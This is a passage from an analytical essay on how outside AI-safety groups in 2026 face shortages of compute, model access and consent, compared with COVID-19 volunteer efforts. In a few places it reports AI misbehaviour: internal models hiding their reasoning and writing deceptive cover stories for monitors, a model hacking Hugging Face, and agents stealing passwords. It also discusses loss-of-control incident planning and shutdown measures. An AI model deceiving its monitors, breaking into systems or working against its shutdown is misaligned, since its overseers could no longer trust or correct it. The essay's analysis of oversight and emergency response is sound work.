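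Agents have done less well at improving something experts have long worked on. METR (2026) looked at a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and estimated that each further 1% gain cost about $2,500 in human labour, though it described this estimate as very uncertain. It then gave six AI models the same task, starting from an already highly optimised record, with up to $10,000 to spend. They made only small contributions, according to The Decoder. METR published the comparison in July, so newer models may already do better.

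Researchers can also avoid the frontier companies by using open-weight models, whose makers publish the parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter them. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for a safety project, enough for about 150 of the $330 jobs in the table. The company also makes an open-weight model, Inkling, but as the programmer Simon Willison pointed out, it does not present Inkling as the strongest model available, "open or closed". Open-weight models let outsiders do many things that a company would never allow with its best model, such as training a model to deceive people and then trying to detect the deception.

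Running the largest of them takes a lot of hardware. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* puts the memory Inkling needs at 2 terabytes, or 600 gigabytes for a compressed version. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory and rents for about $2.50 an hour. A full copy of Inkling therefore needs at least 25 chips, which cost $1,500 a day, or about $550,000 for a full year. That is a lot for one university laboratory, but 50 laboratories sharing a copy would each pay about $11,000 a year.

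The US National Science Foundation funded the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to make this kind of sharing possible. In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, Bau (2024) explained that most academics could not in practice use models with more than about 100 billion parameters, partly because of the engineering. NDIF planned to host such models itself. A researcher writes a short program on an ordinary computer, specifying which of the model's internal values to record or change. NDIF runs the model with those changes and returns the results, so the researcher never needs a copy of the model. The first task was to serve open models, but Bau hoped that companies might one day offer their closed models in the same way, without handing over the parameters. CalCompute, California's planned public computing programme, could eventually help as well.

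Evaluators could save one another money, without any new hardware, by sharing their full results. A frontier company, a university group and an auditor may each pay to run the same test on the same model, and then publish only the final score. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* recommends publishing the full record of every run in a common format. The recommendation comes from people with their own format to promote, but the argument is sound. A group that has spent $9,500 on PaperBench can share its results for free, so the next group can spend its money on something new.

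### Experiments at frontier scale

Cheap experiments can't answer every question about frontier models. Suppose an evaluator suspects that rewarding a model for finishing tasks quickly has taught it to hide its shortcuts. The cleanest experiment would train two copies of the model, one with the reward and one without. Each copy would cost $50 million to $100 million, so Fast Grants' whole budget would pay for one at most. Starting both copies from a late checkpoint and repeating only the final stage of training would cost less, but the company that developed the model owns the checkpoint.

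The same evaluator could try the experiment on an open-weight model for a tiny fraction of the price. It would be a useful warning if the model began to hide its shortcuts, but if it didn't, the evaluator would not know whether the reward was harmless or the model was too weak to learn to hide them. AISI's results are a reason to be careful about extrapolating from one model to another. Newer models gained more from extra compute than older ones, but they did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks.

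METR is taking another approach at OpenAI, where it will look for misbehaviour in a very large training run that the company is paying for anyway. METR needs little compute of its own for this, but it has to study a run OpenAI chose to do and can't order a second one for comparison. A rich donor couldn't solve this by training a model independently, because that model would differ from the one that worries OpenAI's staff.

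### Buying a data centre

Some people in AI safety have proposed addressing the shortages of compute and access together. Philanthropists would buy a data centre for about $1 billion and let safety researchers use it. They would offer the remaining capacity to AI companies if the companies gave outsiders access to their best internal models.

A company that needs the chips has a reason to keep its side of the bargain, whereas it can withdraw a favour at any time. Supporters would rather own the chips than lease them, because a supplier might break a lease when compute became scarce. If the bargain failed, the owners could still use the chips for experiments or rent them to someone else.

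However, a billion-dollar data centre would give a philanthropist little bargaining power. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of its commitments falls due within a year. The data centre's price is 1.4% of the amount due that year. According to Rijo, Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud business alone. A philanthropist with one data centre would be among Anthropic's smallest suppliers and the only one asking for access to unreleased models.

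The high price of short-term compute is the best argument on the other side. A company that is short of chips this month might make large concessions to get a data centre that is ready now. But the owners would have to either keep the data centre free until a company needed it, paying for idle chips that lose value as better ones appear, or interrupt the researchers who were using it. The company might also be unable to deliver what it had promised. In June 2026 the US government decided who could use two of Anthropic's models, and no rental agreement could have overridden the export controls.

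The bargain could also undermine its own purpose, because renting chips to a frontier company helps it build stronger models sooner, and the donors want it to slow down. It would also complicate the evaluators' independence. The researchers who signed the September open letter wanted frontier companies to do no other significant business with the organisations that evaluate them, which would rule out an evaluator renting chips to Anthropic. A separate charity could own the building, but evaluators who relied on its rental income would still have a financial interest in keeping Anthropic happy.

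A donor who only wants to support research can rent chips instead of building a data centre. At $2.50 an hour, $50 million would rent about 2,300 H100s for a year, enough to run some 90 full copies of Inkling continuously. Buying would make more sense if chips became so scarce that nonprofits couldn't afford to rent them. Tinker's price rise and Anthropic's expensive quarter are early signs of scarcity. A donor who waited for clearer signs might not have time to build a data centre.

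## What the cases share and where they differ

Compute is unusual among AI safety's shortages because a small group can buy some. To fill most of the others, outsiders need a company or a government to agree, as they did for a few things in 2020. The table applies the four questions about holders, permission, willingness and speed to each shortage.

| Missing thing | Who held it | Could outsiders make or obtain it without permission? | Did the holder want the gap filled? | What kind of shortage? |
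|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020: research money | The NIH, but private donors had money too | Yes | Yes | Speed, then scale |
| 2020: national counts of cases and tests | State health departments | Yes, mostly from public websites | Many officials did | Speed |
| 2020: tests for patients | Laboratories could design them, but the FDA controlled their use | They could make a test but not offer it widely | Yes, on the FDA's terms | Speed, then scale |
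| 2020: human challenge trials | Governments, ethics boards and specialist clinics | No | Opinions differed | Consent |
| 2020: good advice on masks | Anyone who had read the evidence | Yes | Not until April | Speed |
| 2020: forecasts for ministers | Modellers | Yes, but ministers had to use them | It varied with the minister | Speed |
| 2026: founders and grantmakers | Nobody, since the field has to train them | Yes, over several years | Funders do | Scale |
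| 2026: facts about AI inside companies | Frontier companies | Only fragments | Partly | Consent |
| 2026: binding rules | Legislatures and governments | They can draft rules but not enact them | Opinions differ | Consent |
| 2026: access to unreleased models | Frontier companies | No | Partly, since September | Consent |
| 2026: compute | Cloud companies and other chip owners | Yes, if they can pay | Yes, at the market price | Scale |
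| 2026: action on warnings | Companies and governments | No, apart from precautions at home | Opinions differ | Consent |

For five of the shortages, the answer in the last column is consent rather than speed or scale. Even a faster or richer group couldn't have got what it needed unless whoever held it agreed. Four of those five are from AI. Including more cases would weaken this contrast with COVID a little, since university committees also held up the American drug trials that Fast Grants paid for.

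The cases also differ in how many parties control what outsiders need. The COVID Tracking Project dealt with 56 states and territories, so one that didn't cooperate affected only its own row of the spreadsheet. A frontier company is the only holder of its unreleased model, so if it refuses access, outsiders can't study the model unless a government overrules the company.

### What a quick group can still do

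Agility is still useful in AI, mostly to people who did the work before anyone wanted it. METR and Apollo had done that work by September, which helped them get access when the companies suddenly offered it.

A crisis can also make politicians look for new policies to adopt. Kulveit and technicalities listed policies that Western governments would hardly have discussed before COVID-19, such as closing their borders completely and making unconditional payments to much of the population. They thought outsiders who wanted to influence policy at such moments needed to have experts and contacts ready, as well as a draft.

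An opening of this kind came in July 2026. Two days after OpenAI admitted that its model had hacked Hugging Face, US lawmakers were preparing a bill to let the government shut down dangerous AI models in an emergency, according to SiliconANGLE's *Lawmakers call for a ‘kill switch’ after rogue AI causes alarm* (2026). Gruetzemacher had already proposed a relevant scheme in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026). He distinguished accidents, such as large numbers of agents interacting faster than people can supervise them, from cases in which an AI system works against the people trying to stop it. For accidents, he recommended automatic circuit-breakers, like the rules that halt share trading in a crash. For hostile systems, which would adapt to whatever people did, he wanted officials to plan and authorise a series of increasingly severe measures in advance. Nothing suggests that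 the lawmakers had read this, but a bill needs that sort of detail, and one person with a briefing note could have supplied it that week.

AI agents also let small teams do more. Sentinel, a group that watches for signs of global catastrophe, uses language models to sort millions of news items a week before its forecasters look at them. In November 2025 it employed five part-time forecasters and spent about $300,000 a year, according to rai and Sempere (2025), in *Sentinel*. They estimate that a shallow reading of one Reddit forum costs about 50 cents, so reading 100,000 forums once would cost $50,000, or less if a cheaper model did the first pass. The COVID Tracking Project needed hundreds of volunteers to compile a far smaller daily count.

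In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They had frontier agents write research papers, which expert reviewers rejected. They plan to repeat this with newer models, which may do better. For now, agents probably help a small team most with reading, counting and programming, and less with deciding what to investigate. The frontier companies have the same agents and usually better ones too, so a small team may achieve far more than it used to and still fall further behind them.

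### Defences outside the AI companies

Some defences are useful whatever a frontier company decides. Kapoor and colleagues have founded a nonprofit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, that will work partly on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want safety to depend only on making models behave well or keeping them away from dangerous people. They call resilience the most neglected defence. Their new organisation gives them an interest in that conclusion, but Gruetzemacher also found that published work on loss of control dealt almost entirely with prevention.

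His own proposals include hardware that stops autonomous machines from acting without cryptographic authorisation, and physical controls that let people shut down energy systems quickly. He would also strengthen supplies of food, medicine and electricity. That would limit the damage from an emergency shutdown, and officials are more likely to order one in time if they expect the damage to be manageable.

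Thousands of utilities, hospitals and food suppliers own most of what would need to change, so if one hospital turns an outsider away, they can try another. Five people could help a hospital rehearse a week without its computer network, but they could not rebuild a national grid. Gruetzemacher describes resilience as politically tractable, which seems optimistic for the expensive parts. Even after COVID-19, Congress dropped a proposed $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from the bill that became the Inflation Reduction Act.

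The value of resilience also depends on how capable AI becomes. Kapoor and colleagues expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects, and they reject the view that superintelligence would remove those limits. If they are wrong, a hospital's backup plan may be of little use. Gruetzemacher argues that even a superintelligent system can't escape physical and mathematical limits, so good engineering could ensure that people can still shut it down. Nobody can test that yet, but ordinary precautions plainly help against the agents of 2026, which steal passwords and exploit software flaws.

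### What speed can't obtain

None of this gives an outsider access to the models that worry the companies' own staff. Mills was told that the most advanced internal models had shown patterns of hiding their reasoning or writing a deceptive "cover story" for the people monitoring them. An outsider could study the published models for a year without learning whether this is true. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that detection of such problems relied on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking.

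A group with access can lose it. Foreign researchers lost access to Fable 5 overnight in June, and OpenAI's agreements with its four evaluators cover limited projects that it doesn't have to renew. The companies also choose whom to admit, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has invited a group that campaigns for it to stop training models. The public has no way to find out whether such a group would do worse work than METR, perhaps because it had made up its mind in advance, and whether it would look for things that invited evaluators would not.

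Nor can speed replace scale. Designing an experiment in an afternoon doesn't make it any cheaper to train two frontier models for it.

### The pandemic groups needed institutions too

Outsiders in 2020 relied on large institutions. State employees produced the figures that the COVID Tracking Project copied, and SalivaDirect reached patients because the FDA authorized it and other laboratories ran it. A group can therefore depend on a large institution and still have leverage. Often the leverage came from that dependence, because a small contribution in the right place changed what a very large organisation did. This weakens the case against small groups in AI. It also makes agility seem less important, because the volunteers' speed would have been useless without thousands of slower people collecting test results.

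The terms of access were different, though. Volunteers could read a state's website without the governor's approval, and any competent laboratory could apply to the FDA, which had no test of its own to sell. AI has some similar arrangements. For example, anyone can pay to use a released model. But evaluators have no formal way to apply for access to an unreleased model. The developer has to invite them, and they have to stay on good terms with it to keep their access. A legal right to apply for access would do more to put AI evaluators in the Yale laboratory's position than any increase in their speed.

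### Kulveit's four conditions in 2026

Kulveit and technicalities set four conditions for applying the lessons of COVID-19: a timescale of weeks to years, a role for governments, a visible risk and an engaged public.

AI's troubles have so far been slow enough for people to respond. The break-in at Hugging Face came in July, the companies made their pledges in September, and in December they agreed to hire auditors by a fixed date. But the worst crisis could be much quicker than those leading up to it. Donald Hobson, a reader of *Hinges and crises*, described one in which a researcher runs a program that looks like any other. The program secretly has a laboratory make self-replicating nanotechnology, and within about a day everyone is dead or living in a utopia.

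Kulveit replied that he gave this story less weight than some people did, and he listed slower ones. In one, companies gradually hand over their decisions to AI. In another, an AI system built for computer security causes a major disaster and the world reacts. The second somewhat resembles what happened in 2026, although the systems involved were general-purpose models and the damage fell well short of a disaster. Kulveit also expected advances to come from large teams with expensive computers rather than from a lone programmer, and so far they have. This doesn't settle the argument with Hobson, because rapid progress could still follow a slow start. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, feared that progress could go from fast to uncontrollable once AI systems can improve themselves.

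Governments have a role in AI, since Washington restricted two companies' models in June, but not all of them want a bigger one. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that leaders of frontier companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, while President Trump resisted for fear that China would gain an advantage. In 2020, by contrast, almost nobody had to persuade the government that it should be in charge of COVID-19 tests.

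The risk is partly visible, which is enough to meet the condition. The public knows about several break-ins, but the strongest models and most records of their behaviour remain inside the AI companies. During COVID-19, the rising number of hospital patients was much harder to keep private.

In a late September survey of 2,140 American adults, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Another September poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, which suggests more support for regulation than for a ban.

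These polls may have been taken at a peak in public attention, because they followed a widely discussed resignation and the chief executives' calls for a slowdown. Engagement also involved more action in 2020, when people stayed at home and sewed masks. People worried about AI have mostly been able to do little more than express an opinion. Of those Labow reported on, 39% trusted neither main party to handle the subject well.

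All four conditions therefore hold at least in part, though none of them concerns who owns the models.

### Krakovna's comparison

Kulveit and technicalities referred readers to an earlier comparison by Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher. Early in the pandemic, she asked whether AI would be safer if it advanced gradually. She used a definition of gradual transition, or "slow takeoff", in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so this is slow only compared with a faster takeoff.

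Krakovna was not sure that a slow transition to advanced AI would be much safer than a sudden one if institutions did not improve. A slow transition should let people learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree in time that there is a problem. She pointed out that the pandemic had offered all three advantages and most institutions had wasted them. They had not applied the lessons of SARS, an earlier coronavirus. Many countries failed to use February 2020 to stock up on protective equipment, and articles were still comparing the virus to flu in March.

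The writer of a newsletter on AI alignment was more hopeful. He replied that most institutions had acted within about two months, which was too slow for a virus but would be quick enough for a change that took years. He also argued that developers could prevent dangerous AI systems from arising, whereas nobody can rule out new diseases. At first he claimed that COVID-19 had posed more unfamiliar problems than AI would, but he gave up much of this claim after another reader listed well-understood problems that governments had still mishandled.

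Others doubted the comparison itself. One thought the pandemic was more like a sudden AI breakthrough than gradual progress, because the virus appeared without warning, while AI would become steadily more obvious, as cars did. But experts had warned about pandemics for years, and swine flu, bird flu and Ebola had all caused recent outbreaks. Krakovna also doubted that familiarity with AI would cause alarm, since people with a helpful robot at home might conclude that AI was harmless.

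By 2026 there was evidence for both sides. Lawmakers reacted to the Hugging Face break-in within days, a better response than the virus got in February 2020. But the hopeful reply assumed that decision-makers would have several years to spare, and Anthropic's head of alignment wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", as Mills reported.

Someone who replied to Krakovna made a prediction that has held up particularly well. They expected that if things went reasonably well, technology companies would make most of the important decisions, so the likely failures would come from office politics. Several companies would have similar technology, and some would be as careful with it as New Zealand had been with the virus, while others would lack the will to be. On this view, someone preparing for AI by studying the FDA's mistakes should spend at least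 as much time studying how large companies suppress bad news.

### A reserve team for emergencies

Kulveit and technicalities (2022), in *Case for emergency response teams*, proposed preparing for the next crisis with 30 to 50 reservists, including statisticians, lawyers, policy specialists and people who knew the media. Each would be more than 90% likely to be able to switch to emergency work at two days' notice. A small permanent staff would watch for trouble and run a one- or two-week exercise every year. A dormant legal body would already have money and the power to hire people, which Epidemic Forecasting had lacked when it tried to accept a grant.

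In 2020, the group's main bottleneck was often a shortage of project managers who also understood research, so the proposal called for more managers than the team would strictly need. Spare people are a good idea generally, because if each reservist had an independent 90% chance of being free, a team of ten would be complete only about 35% of the time. The proposal was less clear about when the team should start work, calling for a high bar in one place and a relatively low risk threshold in another. Frequent false alarms would exhaust the volunteers, while a late start would waste their main advantage.

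The original plan never got going. Nuño writes in *History and origins of the Sentinel project* that he revived it in a cheaper form, as Sentinel, and lost most of the original volunteers in the process. He had predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine about two weeks ahead and, with a colleague, made about $19,000 on prediction markets, but he was disappointed not to have helped enough people leave. Sentinel's reserve grew to nine people. It partly assembled during and after Iranian strikes on Israel, which the forecasters had expected a week earlier, but it took no action.

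By November 2025 Sentinel had raised about $700,000 of a $1.6 million budget, none of it for emergency response. Rai and Sempere put the cost of that work at $130,000 for an alert system, $150,000 a year for a head of emergency response, $45,000 for three drills and $100,000 for a fund for urgent spending. The total of $425,000 is a little more than two average Fast Grants. Rai and Sempere would model the work on VaccinateCA, which helped people find unused COVID-19 vaccine doses without waiting for official authority.

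That approach would cover part of an AI emergency. Reservists could warn small organisations about an attack, help them secure their accounts and work out who else was at risk. They could also press officials to settle awkward questions beforehand. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, by someone with five years' experience in humanitarian emergencies, raises the questions of who would declare an international AI emergency and who would speak to the public when many false messages were circulating.

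The rest would need the companies' help. Doctors in many countries could see that patients had COVID-19, but the first sign of an AI system escaping control might be an odd entry in one company's logs. Reservists would need prompt notice, a contact authorised to answer questions, and enough records to tell which systems were affected. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommended that developers write and rehearse procedures for raising the alarm, and that governments consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who disclose problems. Gruetzemacher's plan for containing a runaway system involves data centres, networks, power supplies, factories and robots, which volunteers can't switch off.

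After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI turned to METR and Redwood Research, which it already trusted to some extent. Giving groups like these a list of reservists to call on might therefore achieve more than setting up another organisation. Such a list would not help if a company concealed an emergency.

### Taking a job at the company

People who don't want to wait for an invitation can apply for a job at a frontier company, where a safety researcher may be able to study unreleased models and object to a decision before it takes effect. Carlsmith moved from a major funder of AI safety to Anthropic in 2025.

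Employees can also put pressure on their employers. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described elite researchers leading a rebellion at their own companies. On 9 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over fears that AI could cause human extinction. Researchers had left with similar warnings before, but this time important staff who were still at the company publicly agreed, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that public attention surged in the following days, and that the chief executives' calls for a slowdown added to it. Few campaign groups have probably had as much effect with one post. But Coxon's influence came largely from having worked at Anthropic, and the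 resignation can't be repeated.

Employees have limited influence from inside a company. Several told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Anthropic told her that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. Safety concerns can therefore alter a schedule, but outsiders can't tell whether junior staff influenced the decision.

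Employees also give up some independence. Their employer decides what they work on and what they may publish, and many own shares that lose value if the company slows down. Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August and announced that he would join METR. He argued that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety, because falling behind would harm it too much. If he is right, a conscientious employee can't remove the pressure, because it comes from rival companies. Someone who stays could reply that the same pressure would do more damage in a company whose careful staff had all left.

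Embedded evaluators now get some of the access that a company's employees have, which weakens the case for joining one. But there are very few evaluator positions, and a researcher who can't get one might still be hired as an employee. For a small group, sending one member to work at a company for a year or two makes more sense than sending everyone, since the others can keep criticising the company in public. That member would return understanding how the company makes decisions, although confidentiality agreements might prevent them from sharing the details, and their knowledge of its models would soon be out of date.
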